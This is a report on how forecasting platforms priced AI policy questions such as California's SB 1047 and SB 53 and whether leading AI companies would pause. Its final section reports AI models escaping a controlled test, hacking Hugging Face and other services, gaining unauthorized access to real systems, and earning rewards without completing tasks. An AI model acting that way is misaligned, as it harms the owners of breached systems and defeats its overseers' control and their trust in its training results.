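# Forecasting questions on AI pauses, treaties and binding frontier regulation

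## How forecasting platforms put a probability on AI policy

Forecasting platforms are websites where the public can estimate, or bet on, the chance of future events. Since 2023, users of Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi have estimated the probability that companies or governments will restrain frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Topics include a voluntary pause by a leading AI company, an international AI treaty, a frontier AI law from the US Congress, and the fate of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that proposed safety duties for developers of the largest models.

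All four sites display a percentage, but they produce it in different ways, and the method affects how much a reader can infer from a figure such as 4% or 10%.

### Forecasts, play money and real money

Metaculus users enter probabilities instead of trading, and can revise them at any time. The site publishes the median of their current forecasts, with more weight on recent ones, as the "community prediction". Extreme answers barely move a median. For example, if five people forecast 2%, 3%, 4%, 10% and 60%, the unweighted median is 4%, while the mean is almost 16%. The site hides the community prediction when a question opens, so that the first few forecasts do not anchor the rest. Users compete for scores, leaderboard places and, in tournaments, cash prizes.

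Manifold runs prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, so one can read the price as a probability. Its currency, mana, is play money that users cannot cash out. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024) reported the company's plan to move to a "sweepstakes" model, a legal route around US gambling restrictions. According to Manifold's *Sweepstakes FAQ*, selected questions gained a second version, on the same page and with the same description, in a currency that winners could withdraw as cash, so one question could have two prices. In March 2025 Manifold told its investors that it had closed the cash version, partly because looser federal regulation had removed the need for a workaround.

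People trade with real money on Polymarket and Kalshi. A contract on either platform pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US federal agency, regulates Kalshi. Polymarket runs on a blockchain and allows trading under pseudonyms.

### What a 10-cent contract implies

A trader who buys a Yes contract at 10 cents risks 10 cents to gain 90, which makes money on average only if the event's chance exceeds 10%. A trader who buys a No contract at 90 cents gains 10 cents if the event doesn't happen, which makes money on average only if the chance is below 10%. This is why a 10-cent price is usually read as a 10% probability.

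However, the price need not equal traders' average belief. Suppose that traders hold equal sums, care only about expected profit and stake everything on whichever side they think is underpriced. A dollar buys ten Yes contracts at 10 cents but only 1.11 No contracts at 90 cents, and every Yes needs a matching No. The market balances at these prices when a tenth of the money belongs to traders who think the chance is above 10%. The other traders might put the chance at 9% or at zero, so the average belief could lie anywhere between 1% and 19%. The economist Charles Manski raised this problem in 2006. Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied that the price stays informative under reasonable assumptions about risk, as Maresca (2026) recounts in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*

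Fees also make the price a slightly less exact measure of probability. At 10 cents, they account for less than one percentage point. In a 2022 regulatory filing, Kalshi gave its general fee as 0.07 × C × P × (1 − P), rounded up to the next cent, where C is the number of contracts and P is the price in dollars. A hundred contracts at 10 cents cost $10 plus a fee of $0.63, so a buyer needs to think the chance is above 10.63%. A seller pays the same fee and needs to think the chance is below 9.37%. Someone whose estimate falls between those two figures has no reason to trade. Polymarket used a similar formula until November 20, 2026, with a lower rate for politics and technology ($0.36 on the same trade) and no fee for geopolitics.

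Thin trading can distort the implied probability more. When few orders are waiting, the best offers to buy and sell may be several cents apart, and one person with a few hundred dollars can shift the price. Kalshi's contracts also trade no lower than one cent, so the displayed probability may be 1% even when traders think the chance is one in a thousand.

Prices can also be skewed because traders must tie up money for years. Suppose a treaty contract trades at 10 cents with two years left, and a trader puts the true chance at 5%. A No contract costs 90 cents and is worth 95 cents on average, a gain of 5.6% over two years, or about 2.7% a year. A bond paying 4% a year does better with far less risk, so the trader stays out and the price stays too high. An optimist who puts the chance at 15% expects to gain 50% and buys. Maresca sets out Werner Antweiler's general form of this argument: the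 side that needs less capital finds it easier to trade, which pushes prices towards 50%.

The size of the distortion is unsettled. Lionel Page and Robert Clemen found biases of 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points in a 2013 study of 1,787 markets on the exchange Intrade. Maresca ran a simulation in which language models traded contracts whose true probabilities the experimenter knew, and lengthening the horizon from four days to two years added only 0.72 points. Language models may trade more rationally than people do, so the simulation may understate the distortion in human markets. Either estimate is tolerable for a contract near 50 cents, but a seven-point error would make an event with a true chance of 3% look like it had a 10% chance.

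Paying interest on open positions is the obvious remedy, and in Maresca's simulation it removed about 83% of the loss in accuracy. Kalshi pays a variable rate on cash and open positions, which was 3.50% in March 2026. Polymarket pays 4%, but only on a short list of long-dated markets, mostly about elections and leaders' departures and none about AI policy. Manifold's play money, mana, has no use outside the site, so bonds don't compete for it, but traders still can't use mana locked in one market to bet in another. The *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) describes a Manifold user who noticed how rarely prices approach 100% even when the outcome is certain.

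### Resolution criteria

Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide whether a question resolves as Yes, No or void. Metaculus aptly compares them to a legal contract, since forecasters must answer the text of the criteria even if the title suggests something else. A question on whether California's legislature would pass SB 1047 differs from one on whether the bill would become law, because the governor can veto it. Kalshi's *AIPAUSE* contract covers a safety pause in any AI research at any of four companies, which is a much lower bar than a halt to all frontier training.

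Requiring public reporting can greatly lower a forecast. Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, asked a team of Metaculus's best forecasters whether the United States would build neural networks into its nuclear command systems by 2028. The criteria required credible public reporting of this by 2038. One forecaster gave a 60% chance that it would happen and a 35% chance that the public would then learn of it, which multiplies to 21%. The group's median was 20%. By this forecaster's estimate, treating that 20% as the chance of the event itself would understate it by a factor of three. Forecasts about secret negotiations or pauses inside private companies also depend on both whether the event happens and whether the public learns of it.

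Resolution rules can also fail to settle a question. Metaculus marks a question Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and Annulled when the facts are clear but the wording does not cover them. It scores neither. It warns that questions are harder to write the further ahead they look, and that a heavy burden of proof makes a question more likely to resolve No. Real-money markets have the same problem. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes how traders staked more than $59 million on whether Polymarket would launch its US platform by the end of 2025. The company opened the platform to a small group of testers, traders disagreed about whether this counted as "live", and the dispute went to a blockchain vote.

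### Scoring a forecast

The commonest measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

(p − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A 10% forecast scores (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01 if the event does not happen and (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 if it does. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters get the best average score by reporting what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example of a rule that is not proper, where the score is the probability placed on the correct outcome. Under that rule, a forecaster asked whether a fair die will land on six does better on average by answering 5% than by giving the honest 17%. Metaculus scores its users with another proper rule, the logarithm of the probability given to what happened,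 which penalizes confident errors more severely than the Brier score does.

A single resolved question is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, and for rare events it is usually misleading. Suppose an event has a true chance of 10%, and one forecaster says 10% while another says 1%. Nine times in ten the event does not happen, and the 1% forecaster gets the better score. Even after twenty independent questions like this, the 1% forecaster has the better total 39% of the time. AI policy questions are also not independent, since one election or serious accident could shift many of them together.

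### Deadline decay

Most AI policy questions have the form "will this happen by that date", and forecasts on such questions fall as time runs out even when there is no news. This fall is deadline decay. If the event has a constant chance h of happening in each year, the probability that it happens within t years is

1 − (1 − h)^t

If an event has the same chance h of happening each year, a forecast of 10% with two years left implies (1 − h)² = 0.90, so h is about 5.1%. If forecasters learn nothing new, their forecast should fall to 5.1% with one year left, 2.6% with six months left and 0.4% with one month left. A chart of the question would show a steep decline even though nobody had changed their estimate of the yearly chance. If the forecast is still 10% with one year left, forecasters have roughly doubled that estimate.

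The constant rate is a simplification, because legislatures sit in sessions and governors have deadlines for signing bills, so a new law is more likely in some weeks than others. The probability on a neglected Metaculus question can also fall too slowly, because each forecast stands until its author changes or withdraws it. In a real-money market, the upward bias in low prices should shrink as the payout date approaches, which makes the price fall faster than the formula implies.

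### How accurate the platforms have been

The platforms report good accuracy. Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.108 for its community prediction on questions that resolved in 2021, and *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* gives a figure of 0.127 for all questions, evaluated at all times. Manifold says its forecasts are within 4 percentage points of the true probability on average. Such scores depend heavily on which questions a site asks. If only 5% of the events on a list happen, a person who answers 5% to every question gets a Brier score of 0.0475 without knowing anything about the events.

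Comparisons on the same events are more informative. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) scored daily forecasts of the 2024 US presidential race, partly with data that Kalshi supplied. Four large markets scored between 0.166 and 0.185, while three models based on polls scored between 0.241 and 0.252 (lower is better). But every daily score in the national race depends on one outcome, Donald Trump's win, and the markets had put his chances 5 to 10 points higher than the leading models did. The nineteen Senate races add some breadth, and Kalshi also beat the two models that covered them. In 24 House districts, where Kalshi's contracts drew under $250,000 in total, the polling site FiveThirtyEight did better, scoring 0.192 to Kalshi's 0.241.

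The broadest evidence comes from *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026), which analysed 353 million trades in 429,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts up to the end of 2025. It tested calibration, for example whether contracts priced at 70 cents pay out 70% of the time. Political contracts on Kalshi had the best Brier score of six subject areas, 0.119, but by far the worst calibration, with an average error of 11.7 percentage points against 2.2 for the next worst. The Brier score also depends on how well prices distinguish events that happen from events that do not, and political prices distinguished them well despite being too close to 50%.

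Le expresses the compression as a slope. Multiplying a price's log-odds by the slope gives the log-odds that such contracts paid out. For political contracts with more than a month to run, Kalshi's slope was 1.73. Applied on its own, that slope turns a 10-cent price into a chance of about 2%, while Polymarket's average political slope of 1.45 gives about 4%. If AI policy contracts behave like other political ones, their low prices have overstated the odds. That is a large assumption. Le left out trades below 5 cents, and many of the political contracts concern elections, which have a fixed date and are certain to produce a winner. About 40% of the resolved political contracts on Kalshi ended as Yes, but a binding AI treaty has almost no base rate, meaning a record of how often the outcome has occurred in similar past cases.

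Sceptics can therefore object that the evidence is weakest for AI policy questions. The events are rare, the deadlines may be years away, and the forecasters on a given question may be a few dozen people who chose it because they are interested in AI. Metaculus says that errors balance out in a crowd "provided the whole group is not biased in the same way". Crane and Strumpf offer a partial answer for large markets. Kalshi's election traders were 86% male and half were under 30, but this did not tilt the prices, because people with more than 100 trades supplied 93% of the volume and their positions were unrelated to the politics of their home areas. On PredictIt, an exchange that capped each trader at $850 per contract, positions in 2016 followed party registration more closely. A play-money market with thirty traders gives the professionals who would correct a shared bias even less reason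 to take part.

Defenders of these questions reply that policymakers and journalists will form expectations about AI law anyway, and that the usual alternative to forecasts is commentary nobody scores. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* makes this case against pundits and cites the site's own results in an annual forecasting contest, where the community prediction beat 99.5% of entrants in 2023 and 97.7% in 2024. This is a convincing defence of asking the questions at all, because a dated probability under written rules can be checked, unlike a claim such as "a treaty is looking more likely". It gives much less reason to think that a difference between 3% and 6% is meaningful on a treaty question with forty forecasters and three years to run.

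## California's SB 1047 and the bill that followed it

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and forecasters on three platforms estimated its chances of becoming law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, a clearer outcome than most questions about frontier AI law have had.

In its final form the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Fortune (2024) reported that developers of these models would have had to limit any significant risks they found in safety testing, write a technical plan for addressing safety risks, and be able to shut a model down completely. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), enforcement would have involved civil penalties, a nine-member board, and a state agency responsible for updating the computing threshold. Google, Meta and OpenAI campaigned against the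 bill. On the day of the veto, Fortune (2024) reported that Elon Musk supported the bill and that Anthropic, which had obtained amendments, took no explicit side on the final text.

### From introduction to veto

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On the Proposed California SB 1047* went through the February text section by section and announced a Manifold market, *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?* The market's rules allowed for lesser changes but excluded a version so gutted that it did essentially nothing. The state Senate approved the bill on May 21, by 32 votes to 1 according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's chronology. There is no way to tell how traders reacted, because no dated price can be found for this or any other SB 1047 market between February and August.

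Wiener amended the bill heavily on August 15. He dropped a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and the penalty for perjury. The new text required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophic harm, instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that their models would not cause it. In *AI #78*, Mowshowitz thought the new version was more likely to pass but less beneficial overall.

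The amendments also drew attention to a flaw in a narrower market, Manifold's *Will California AI bill (SB-1047) be signed into law*, which could resolve Yes only if the final law still required a "kill switch" for large models. Its creator had read the original bill as requiring developers to shut down even copies that other people were running. A trader replied that the duty had only ever covered copies under the developer's control. The creator then confirmed that the market would resolve No unless the final law also covered copies outside the developer's control. After that, even a trader who was certain Newsom would sign could put the chance of Yes near zero.

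The Assembly passed the bill on August 28 by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate approved the amended text by 30 to 9. The outcome then depended on Governor Newsom, who had until September 30 to decide. Traders initially put the chance of a veto at about 50%. Mowshowitz recorded that the chance of the bill becoming law fell from 46% to 20% on Polymarket on September 17, after Newsom publicly expressed concern about its "chilling effect".

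The surviving copy of Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* dates from about September 20. Its 35 traders put the chance of a veto at 77%, of Newsom signing at 17%, and of the bill becoming law without a signature at 6%. The same page lists the prices of two related markets. The table gives each price as a probability that the bill would become law, along with its Brier score, given that the answer was No.

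| Date in 2024 | Market | Chance of law | Participants | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 17, before the fall | Polymarket | 46% | 519 over the market's life | 0.212 |
| September 17, after the fall | Polymarket | 20% | 519 over the market's life | 0.040 |
| About September 20 | Manifold, three-way market (17% + 6%) | 23% | 35 | 0.053 |
| About September 20 | Manifold, copy of the Metaculus question | 23% | 28 at resolution | 0.053 |
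| About September 20 | Manifold, Mowshowitz's market | 26% | 103 at resolution, in its cash version | 0.068 |

A 50% forecast would have scored 0.25, so the late-September prices did four to six times better. They were also close to one another. But they were all forecasts of the same decision, so they count as only one success, and they were made after the governor had hinted at his answer.

Manifold's *[Metaculus] Will California Senate Bill 1047* was priced at 23%, the same as the price for the bill becoming law with or without a signature. But it took its resolution from a Metaculus question whose criteria required the governor's signature, so on a literal reading it should have matched the 17% for signing. A trader who trusted that reading could have bought "sign" at 17 mana and No on the Metaculus copy at 77, spending 94 mana on a pair that would pay 100 whatever Newsom did. Traders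 may have left the gap open because the question's title is only about whether the bill would "be enacted", or because a profit of six mana wasn't worth their time. The 23% is also not Metaculus's community prediction. The stored page of Metaculus's *Will California Senate Bill 1047* shows that the question resolved No, but no forecast history can be found.

Polymarket's contract drew about $554,000 in volume from 519 traders, according to Struct, which tracks trading on the site. Under its rules, the market stayed open until September 30 even after a veto, in case legislators overrode the governor. An override takes two-thirds of each house. The bill had passed the Senate with 30 of 40 votes, which was enough, but its 48 of 80 votes in the Assembly were six short. Mowshowitz had also pointed out in August that California's legislators never override a veto. In the last recorded trades, Yes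 cost 0.1 cents. Some holders of No sold at 99.8 cents, giving up the last 0.2 cents.

### The 15% base rate and the 50% price

Newsom vetoes about 15% of the bills that reach him, but traders started from a 50% chance that he would veto SB 1047. The forum post *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto SB1047?* asked the three people with the largest No positions on Manifold to explain the difference. The poster granted that controversial bills might be vetoed more often than average but had seen no evidence of it, and doubted that SB 1047 was very controversial among California's politicians. Polls also favoured the bill, and Newsom might not want to look soft on large technology companies.

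One participant put the chance of a veto at 80% and rejected the base rate because the bill was so unusual. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, had publicly opposed it, and another participant believed she had never before spoken out against a state bill by a California Democrat. Seven Democrats had voted No, and others had not voted, which one participant took as a polite No. The poster was told that Newsom might be less willing than legislators to defy Pelosi because he wanted to be president and would carry the blame alone. The poster was not fully persuaded, and noted that Pelosi would be 88 by the next presidential election.

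Bayes' rule shows how strong these arguments had to be to raise the probability of a veto from 15%. A 15% chance is odds of 0.15 to 0.85, or about 0.18 to 1. Reaching 50% means multiplying those odds by 5.7, and reaching 80% means multiplying them by about 23. A trader at 50% therefore had to believe that SB 1047's unusual features were nearly six times as common among the bills Newsom vetoed as among those he signed.

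Six is believable for a bill with this much organised opposition. Twenty-three is a bold claim, though Newsom's remarks on September 17 could justify it on their own. Counting how often Newsom vetoed bills with seven or more Democratic No votes would have tested part of the argument. The person who raised those votes admitted they hadn't checked, and nobody else in the discussion supplied the count.

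Another reply gave a veto a 60% chance and described the writer's own Manifold position as "in large part an emotional hedge". Someone who wants a bill to become law can bet on a veto to win something if the bill fails. Without that motive, this trader would have bet much less on a veto. Such hedging breaks the assumption that traders care only about expected profit, and it can move the price in a small market. Here it raised the odds of a veto, which did happen, but the extra betting wasn't based on information about the outcome.

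The veto is only modest evidence about who was right. It favours a forecast of 80% over one of 50% by 1.6 to 1, and over the 15% base rate by 5.3 to 1. That is reason to distrust the raw base rate for a bill like this one, but a price of 50% in early September may well have been reasonable. Traders also revised that price quickly when the governor spoke.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had opposed the bill, was harsher. He wrote after the veto that the outcome had been obvious to everyone paying attention since the "chilling effect" remarks, and that the markets had been poor throughout, perhaps because there was too little trading. Mowshowitz asked why, in that case, nobody had taken the free money. A No contract on Polymarket at 80 cents offered a 25% return in under two weeks, so tying up the money was hardly an obstacle. Ball's explanation is plausible for Manifold, where the market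 had 35 traders, but less so for a market with half a million dollars in volume.

### Would companies have left California?

Opponents of SB 1047 said it would drive the industry out of California. CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024) publicised an analysis by the consultancy Encina Advisors, which concluded that substantial parts of the state's AI-related industries would close or move. Traders on Manifold could bet on similar claims in conditional markets. As of about September 20, they gave a 12% chance that, if SB 1047 passed, at least two AI organisations would significantly shift operations out of California and blame the bill. They gave a 21% chance that Greg Tanaka and his company would leave, as he had said they would.

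A conditional market pays out normally if its condition comes true and returns everyone's stake if it does not. Suppose a trader buys Yes at 12 mana. If the bill becomes law, the contract pays 100 or nothing, depending on whether the organisations leave. If the bill fails, the trader gets the 12 mana back. The purchase breaks even on average when

P(law) × [100 × P(leave | law) − 12] = 0

The probability of the law cancels out, leaving P(leave | law) = 12%. The price is an estimate of what would happen under the law, however unlikely the law is.

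The veto meant that the condition failed, so there was nothing to settle. Under the rules of a related Manifold market on open-source models, *If passed, will SB 1047 cover any Open Source model before 2029*, a veto by Newsom would make the market void. Some titles said only "if passed", which could be read to mean passage by the legislature, but a bill that never took effect could not have driven anyone away. The 12% and the 21% will therefore never be scored, and Encina's prediction was not tested either.

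The prices themselves may also be unreliable. The law's probability doesn't affect the fair price, but it does affect the profit a trader can expect from correcting a wrong one. A trader who thought the chance of departures was 4%, not 12%, could buy No at 88 mana and would expect to gain 8 mana if the law were certain to be enacted. With the law at 23%, the expected gain falls to 1.8 mana, about 2% of the stake, so traders had little reason to correct a mistaken price. Estimating how many departures the law would cause also requires the chance of departures without it, which the conditional probability doesn't provide. Asking companies to name SB 1047 as the reason helps only if they answer honestly.

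A joint market avoids voiding, because it prices every combination of two events. Manifold's *Will SB 1047 become law?* combined the bill with the question of whether Meta would publish the weights of its next model, Llama 4. An undated copy with 16 traders shows these prices:

| | Llama 4 open | Llama 4 not open |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 becomes law | 4% | 4% |
| SB 1047 does not become law | 71% | 21% |

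Dividing along each row gives a 50% chance of an open Llama 4 with the law (4 out of 8) and 77% without it (71 out of 92). Traders seem to have thought the law would discourage open release, or at least that the two would not go together. But the first figure is calculated from two prices so small that rounding alone could move it by six points. In a later copy, with 17 traders, Manifold shows 0.7% and 0.6% for the two outcomes with the law. These prices still imply a 54% chance of open release with the law (0.7 out of 1.3), but few traders have a reason to keep such small prices in proportion.

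Share prices offer another test of the economic claims. Mowshowitz observed that technology stocks did not move noticeably on September 17, when the bill's odds fell by 26 points, or on the first trading day after the veto. If the bill had seriously threatened the industry, Nvidia's shares in particular should have risen. This is evidence against predictions of ruin, but the test can't detect moderate costs. If SB 1047 would have cut Nvidia's value by 20%, a 26-point fall in its odds should have lifted the shares by about 5%, a noticeable rise. A 2% cut implies a rise of only half a percent, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary daily movement.

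### SB 53 and New York

Newsom's veto message said that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" and promised to work with the legislature on another. He also commissioned a report on frontier models from a group of experts. Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on the group's recommendations. It was a much weaker measure, centred on making developers disclose their safety protocols, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, a date given in Manifold's *Will federal legislation pre-empt CA SB 53 by Nov 2028?*

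Traders predicted this no better than chance. Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* required a bill primarily about AI safety to pass both chambers and be signed by the governor. Three stored copies show its price and the prices of two related questions, but not how many traders those two questions had.

| Stored copy, 2025 | Traders | California AI safety bill in 2025 | More California AI laws before July | New York AI safety bill in 2025 |
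|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, January 31 | 10 | 51% | 44% | 25% |
| Manifold, June 8 | 12 | 47% | 16% | 24% |
| Manifold, September 13 | 13 | 52% | not listed | 63% |

The market had 17 traders when it resolved Yes on October 4. Its three earlier prices score 0.240, 0.281 and 0.230, close to the 0.25 that a constant 50% forecast would score. The last price comes from a copy of the Manifold page stored on September 13 and could be weeks out of date, because a copy stored on October 13, after the resolution, still shows 52% and 13 traders.

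It was partly reasonable for the forecast to stay flat, because California passes and signs most of its bills in late summer and early autumn, and few of the year's opportunities for a law had gone by June. If a law had been equally likely on any day of the year, the shrinking time left would have lowered the forecast from 51% at the end of January to about 36% by June 8. The forecast for further AI laws before July did fall, from 44% to 16%, because that question's deadline came before the signing season.

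The market's late-summer price is harder to excuse. Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported on August 27 that SB 53 faced a critical committee vote that Friday and that the session would end on September 12. In Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, Ball, who had spent part of the year as a White House adviser, gave a roughly 75% chance that Newsom would sign SB 53 by the end of September. That forecast scores 0.063. It also set a stricter condition than the Manifold market, which allowed three more months and would have accepted other AI safety bills, so the market's price should have been higher than Ball's figure. The market had 13 traders and a top profit of 417 mana, so a well-informed person had almost nothing to gain from correcting the price.

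The New York price stayed at about 25% through early June and had reached 63% by the September copy. Most of the rise was probably due to New York's legislature passing the RAISE Act, its own safety bill for frontier models, in mid-June. As with SB 1047, it was still uncertain whether the governor would sign. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an agreed version in December 2025. If the question counted that law, the 63% scores 0.14 and the earlier 25% scores 0.56.

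## Whether a leading AI company would pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose one if the companies refused. No major developer agreed. We found no recorded forecast on the six-month request itself. The earliest surviving question about whether a company would pause opened on Metaculus on May 17, eight weeks after the letter.

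OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in 2026. Whether those pauses count as the kind forecasters were estimating depends on how much work each question required a company to stop, and for what reason.

### Three Metaculus questions

Metaculus users jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) used the narrowest wording on motive in *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models*, which covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with a deadline at the end of 2024. Pausing a single model was enough, but the company had to do it "because they detect dangerous capabilities", so a pause after an accident might not have counted. The question drew 52 forecasters and resolved No for all three companies on January 13, 2025. No forecast history survives, so the forecasters' confidence is unknown.

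Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (May 2023) could resolve positively only if the companies committed to "constrain their AI's capabilities" before 2026. A copy of the question page, probably from about mid-2025, shows a community prediction of 10% from 58 forecasters, with the middle half of forecasts between 5% and 17.2%. By November 2, 2025, the prediction was 0.5%, with 59 forecasters.

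The third question required a much broader pause, but an announcement by one company would be enough. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024) opened on March 1, 2024 and covered a pause on all "training runs above a certain size for safety reasons". The deadline was again the end of 2025. The community prediction was 2.5% when the question had 85 forecasters. By about mid-October 2025, with 129 forecasters, it had fallen to 0.1%, the lowest probability Metaculus accepts.

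The last two questions almost certainly resolved No, but their official results are unconfirmed because no copy of either survives from after their deadline. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) described a pause in August 2026 as OpenAI's first in response to safety concerns. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic was the second leading company to disclose a pause. As for a joint commitment, Anthropic was still calling at the end of August 2026 for a mechanism to coordinate the pace of development.

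### How much of the fall was deadline decay

Manifold ran its own market on the third question, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, and took the resolution from Metaculus. Under the resolution criteria reproduced there, the announcement of a pause of any length, even one day, would have counted. The price was 12% with 57 traders in late 2024, and 4% with 59 traders in a copy that dates from no later than February 2025.

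The table compares each surviving figure with what the previous figure would have become if it had changed only because less time remained before the deadline. This calculation assumes a constant daily chance of the event. Dates marked "about" are estimates.

| Question | Date of copy | Platform and participants | Probability | From decay alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement | About July 2025 | Metaculus, 58 forecasters | 10% | |
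| Joint statement | November 2, 2025 | Metaculus, 59 forecasters | 0.5% | 3.4% |
| Pause of all large runs | About November 2024 | Manifold, 57 traders | 12% | |
| Pause of all large runs | About February 2025 | Manifold, 59 traders | 4% | 9% |
| Pause of all large runs | About July 2025 | Metaculus, 85 forecasters | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| Pause of all large runs | About mid-October 2025 | Metaculus, 129 forecasters | 0.1% | 1.1% |
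| Pause of all large runs | November 2, 2025 | Metaculus, 133 forecasters | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The forecast on a joint statement seems to have fallen in two stages. The copy from November 2 shows a change of 2.3 percentage points over the previous week, which must have been a fall from 2.8% because the forecast ended at 0.5%. The shrinking time left would by itself have lowered the forecast from 10% to about 3.8% by late October, or to about 2% if the older copy dates from March rather than July. It can therefore explain most of the fall up to then, but not the fall in the last week, when it should have lowered the forecast by only 0.3 points.

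News may have caused that last drop, but a more mundane cause seems likelier. Only one forecaster joined between the two copies, so the median must have moved because existing forecasters revised their answers or because old answers dropped out of the calculation. Old answers would have dropped out if Metaculus had begun removing stale forecasts automatically that autumn, but it is unclear whether it had. Either way, the 10% may well have been out of date for months.

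Metaculus's forecast on the question about large training runs fell from 2.5% to 0.1% while 44 people joined the original 85 forecasters. The new forecasters could see that the year was nearly over and no company was preparing a halt, but some of the original ones may not have looked at the question since 2024.

Manifold's fall from 12% to 4% was much faster than decay alone would produce. Only two traders joined, but the total traded rose from 9,225 mana to about 14,000, so a few people probably corrected a price that was too high. The corrected price fits Metaculus well, since 4% in February decays to 2.3% by July. That agreement is only weak evidence of accuracy, because Manifold's traders knew that Metaculus would settle their market and could copy its forecast.

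### Kalshi's broader contract

Kalshi listed its *AIPAUSE* contract on December 19, 2024. It pays out if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind pauses development or training of any model, "or any other AI research, for safety reasons", before 2027. The terms set no minimum size or length.

The full terms accept the companies' own releases as evidence, as well as reporting by The New York Times, but the summary on the market page, which most traders would read, mentions only the Times. Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market*, which preserves a copy of the page from February 26, 2026, concludes that traders were effectively betting on whether the Times would publish a certain kind of article. In January, one trader called the question weird because companies "routinely pause development and delay the release of models over safety concerns".

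If that trader was right, anyone reading the contract literally should have priced it near 100%. Yet ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* recorded 10% on June 3, 2026, and Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* showed 13% in a copy saved on June 8. The low price makes sense if traders expected Kalshi to require a prominent, newsworthy halt. Someone certain that a company would quietly suspend a project might still pay no more than 10 cents if they saw only a 10% chance that the newspaper would report it as a safety pause.

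Both figures are based on very little money. Traders had exchanged $4 in the 24 hours before ClearMarket's reading. Kalshi's page showed $27,258 in total volume by February, while ClearMarket reported about $5,000 in June, so the two probably count volume differently. No count of traders is available. One small order could have caused the three-point rise in five days.

Traders may also not have known about some relevant events. In its statement of August 31, 2026, Anthropic said it had discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model in February, after the model began to earn rewards without completing its tasks. In April it froze all changes to its main training environments for about a month while it rebuilt them. Neither event is clearly a pause, because in February the company resumed from an earlier version of the model, and the April freeze applied to changes in the environments,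 not to training. But the contract's wording is loose enough that a trader who knew about them could have argued for Yes before the June prices.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

OpenAI's first pause had two causes. In July some of its models escaped a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. Then on August 7 OpenAI concluded that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its internal safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. According to Forlini, the policy committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level.

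OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on August 18 that the company had done no reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In this stage of training, models learn by trial and error to earn rewards. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many workloads involving Astra, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

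This is close to the scenario jleibowich and will_aldred described in 2023, in which a company finds a dangerous capability in one of its models and pauses work on it. The pause came nineteen months after their deadline. A strict judge might still question whether the capability caused the two-week halt, because OpenAI also cited the hack. The pause fits the question on large training runs less well. OpenAI held back its largest run while smaller ones went ahead, which resembles a size limit, but it did not announce that all runs above some size would stop.

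Forecasters estimating the odds of the August pause might have considered two uncertainties about a company with a written commitment to pause at a threshold, which were whether its models would reach the threshold and whether it would keep its word. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training if capabilities outran its ability to control them, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted. OpenAI did pause, but it was rewriting the policy on the day it announced the pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

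Anthropic's summer pause was narrower. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explained that after its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, the company paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks in which a model practises) for several weeks and suspended some cybersecurity evaluations. Most of the training had resumed by August 31. Anthropic chose what to stop by risk rather than size, so the pause could not have met the Metaculus wording on large runs. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) said of both companies that "neither is stopping".

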